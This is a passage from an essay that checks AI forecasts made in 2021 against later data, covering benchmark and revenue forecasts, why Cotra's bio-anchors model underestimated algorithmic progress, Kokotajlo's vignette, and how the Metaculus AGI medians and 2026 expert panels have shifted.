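|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

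On the same measure, the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had expected only 13% of the first year's gain on MATH and 41% of the gain on MMLU. The forecasts for 2025 were clearly better, but "mostly right" slightly overstates their accuracy, because two of the five medians were more than 12 points too low. Some forecasters may also have been helped by the results of OpenAI's o3, 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which the organisers added to the survey as new starting scores several weeks after it opened.

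These forecasters were also atypical. Cotra took part and came third. Half of the participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were unlikely to be as cautious as the forecasters in 2021. They also had to look only one year ahead, whereas the Hypermind forecasters had to look up to four.

The forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which was at the high end of the growth rates forecasters mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion.

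## How have the 2021 dates for AGI held up?

It's too early to judge the 2021 dates for AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived by the forecasters' definitions. But Cotra's date of about 2050 depended on trends that people can now check, and she badly underestimated one of them. Many forecasters, including Cotra, have since moved to much earlier dates, but a large panel of experts still gives 2050.

### How Cotra's model works

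Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. For the most natural one, she started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much training a model of that size would need. That depends on how far ahead the model has to plan, because learning from tasks that last weeks or years takes far more computation per lesson than learning from tasks that last seconds. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for different planning lengths. Her most extreme anchor was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny worms. She then combined the anchors, weighting each by how plausible she found it.

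She then projected how much computation developers would have each year, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = money spent on a training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the amount required. She estimated that amount as a range, so the model gives a probability for each year. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives her median as 2053, slightly later than she remembered. By 2022 she had moved her own forecast to 2040.

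The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 took very roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond that. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, getting there takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. That is about 22 years at g = 3.6, which gives 2042, and just under 12 years at g = 10.7, which gives 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

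### Why her date was so late

According to Alexander, Cotra expected yearly growth of roughly 3.6, but actual growth was 10.7. He took the comparison from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against newer data from Epoch AI. Tom Davidson had published that version in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043.

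| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they did not account for companies making their training runs longer.

Over five years, the gap in effective compute compounds to (10.7 / 3.6)⁵, or about 230-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 65, and everything else for about 3.5. The total depends heavily on the rates used. Davidson's interactive model used growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and some estimates of actual growth are nearer 12-fold. Together, those rates would make the gap about 2,500-fold.

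Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something that no model can do yet.

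Her adjustment explains only a small part of the error. Over five years, it made her forecast too low by a factor of about 3.6, while the trend in the paper was too low by a factor of about 18. Alexander thinks the trend was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and progress is faster on hard tasks.

The threefold figure is fairly well supported, but it may be too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months, which is about the same rate. The usual source for the threefold figure, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, uses data that end in 2023 and mostly covers initial training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16-fold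 to 60-fold a year, including improvements from later training. But this is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls, and the best models don't necessarily improve that fast.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this in passing while arguing that such a complicated model could really depend on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the trends in hardware and algorithms. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects.

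Alexander finds the history encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a date close to current forecasts. Crox got 2030 from Davidson's model, but updating the growth rates only moved its date from about 2040 to late 2034. He got the rest by estimating how much AI research the models of 2024 could already automate, which cut the computation needed for full automation by a factor of several thousand. Cotra's method therefore needed a better estimate of the computation required, as well as better growth rates. Current forecasts could also still turn out to be wrong.

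### Was the method at fault?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods wouldn't work until the 2050s, he reasoned, people would probably find better ones first, so AI would arrive before Cotra's date either way. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right about the date, although no such new kind of AI has appeared and existing methods have instead improved faster than Cotra expected.

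A critic who replied to Alexander on LessWrong gave Yudkowsky much more credit. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is off by about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel. With five such guesses, the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the answer, and the critic thought the nematodes were a sign that Cotra had made guesses of that kind. Alexander had pointed out that the model's date barely changes if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead. The critic replied that there is little reason to trust a method's middle estimates when its estimates at both ends are absurd.

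They also disagreed about the practice of running models for longer before they answer, which took off in 2024. The critic saw it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, while Alexander thought it was too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky seems to have been closer on the date, but "sooner than 2050" is much easier to get right than a probability for every year.

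In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later publicised another weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph had pointed out in a comment on the review. Cotra had guessed that AI algorithms were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparing technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet even at the slow rate Cotra assumed, algorithms would improve 190-fold in twenty years. Still, an error of a factor of 300 moves her date by only about four and a half years at the growth she expected, and by less than two and a half at the actual rate.

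### Kokotajlo's trends and his date

Kokotajlo also underestimated algorithmic progress, though by less than Cotra did. In the 2025 entry of *What 2026 looks like*, better algorithms have cut the cost of training a giant model tenfold since 2020, and better hardware has cut it tenfold again, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars costs ten million.

Each of those tenfold gains works out to 1.58-fold a year. That is near the top of the range of current estimates for hardware, about 1.35 to 1.6, but far too slow for algorithms. Threefold algorithmic progress a year gives a factor of 243 over five years, about 24 times what he predicted. Together with his figure for the largest training run of 2024, this rate implies that effective compute would grow about 5.6-fold a year after GPT-3. That is closer to the actual rate than Cotra's 3.6, but still only about half of it.

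Despite using similar trends, Kokotajlo expected AGI about twenty years before Cotra expected transformative AI. In a comment on the vignette after ChatGPT came out, he recalled that his median when he wrote it was "something like 2029", but he didn't define the milestone. The difference probably comes mostly from how much computation he thought AGI would need, which the vignette doesn't specify. His date could still be right if AGI needs more computation than he assumed, because effective compute has grown faster than he expected.

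In the same comment he described an unfinished chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over. He expected the story to reach the singularity, a period of runaway technological change, by around 2028 or 2029. He had stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to get the rest online. Readers can't score the chapter because he didn't publish it, and he gave the 2029 date more than a year after the vignette, so both are weaker evidence of foresight than the entries he posted in 2021.

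### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, and they set very different tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to
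- do better than three quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a harder list of requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it. Given a suitable robot body, it must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Finally, it must average at least 90% on MMLU and score at least 75% in every subject.

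These are the community's median dates at various times:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2032 (in August) | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2032 and 2047 figures come from a forum commenter's reading of the question's history. If they are right, the median for weakly general AI was probably between them when Kokotajlo posted the vignette in August 2021. The early 2022 and 2023 figures are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which attributes the change mostly to progress in language models. Both medians moved by between 16 and 26 years in about a year, although the criteria were the same,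 so the 2021 forecasts were evidently not very stable.

Neither question had resolved when Metaculus showed the most recent of these medians. The 2023 median for weakly general AI, January 2026, is the only one in the table that has passed, so that forecast now looks too early. It could still turn out to be right. Under the rules that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, the question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described a system that people later judge to have met the criteria, so an existing system could settle it with a date in the past. If there is a dispute, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

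The general AI question doesn't match most people's idea of AGI very well either. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do most office work and still be unable to build the car. It is too loose because a system could pass every test without being able to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make them expect AGI sooner.

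### Judging a date by later forecasts

Until AGI arrives, the only direct evidence about these dates is that it hasn't, which slightly favours the later ones. Suppose one forecaster in 2021 had given a 30% chance of AGI by now and another had given 4%. They would have given 70% and 96% chances to what actually happened, and that difference is too small to show much about which forecaster was better. AGI in 2030 wouldn't refute a median of 2050, since half of the forecaster's probability was on dates before 2050, but it would count heavily against a forecaster who had given less than a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

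People tend to compare the 2021 dates with newer forecasts, but those keep changing. In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was April 2030. That October it was June 2033, and in the second half of 2026 it was November 2030. Forecasters also read one another's work, so their agreement may add little evidence.

Two forecasts from 2026 would lead to opposite conclusions about how well the 2021 dates for AGI have held up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new dates in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a large panel surveyed in April and May.

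| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel's experts | AI outdoes professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
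| Panel's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047 |

The panel's definition also requires the AI to be on sale, to beat those professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and to cost no more than five times as much as a human. The panel's dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that they won't agree by then moves the experts' median later, to roughly 2057.

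The AI Futures Project's first milestone is narrower than the panel's and could come years earlier. Its second milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, so the definitions can't explain why the dates are so far apart. The experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Some of the difference may be due to timing. The panel answered about six months before Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast, which they did mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

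The panel's dates are probably too late, judging by how similar groups have done recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of those problems. That doesn't show that AI will soon outperform people in every office job, because mathematical proofs are much easier to check than most work.

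The AI Futures Project's forecast is a poor test of Kokotajlo's 2029 date for a different reason. He helped write it, so any agreement between the two isn't independent evidence that he was right. As recently as August 2026 he gave the forecast's first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so he has believed something similar for at least five years.
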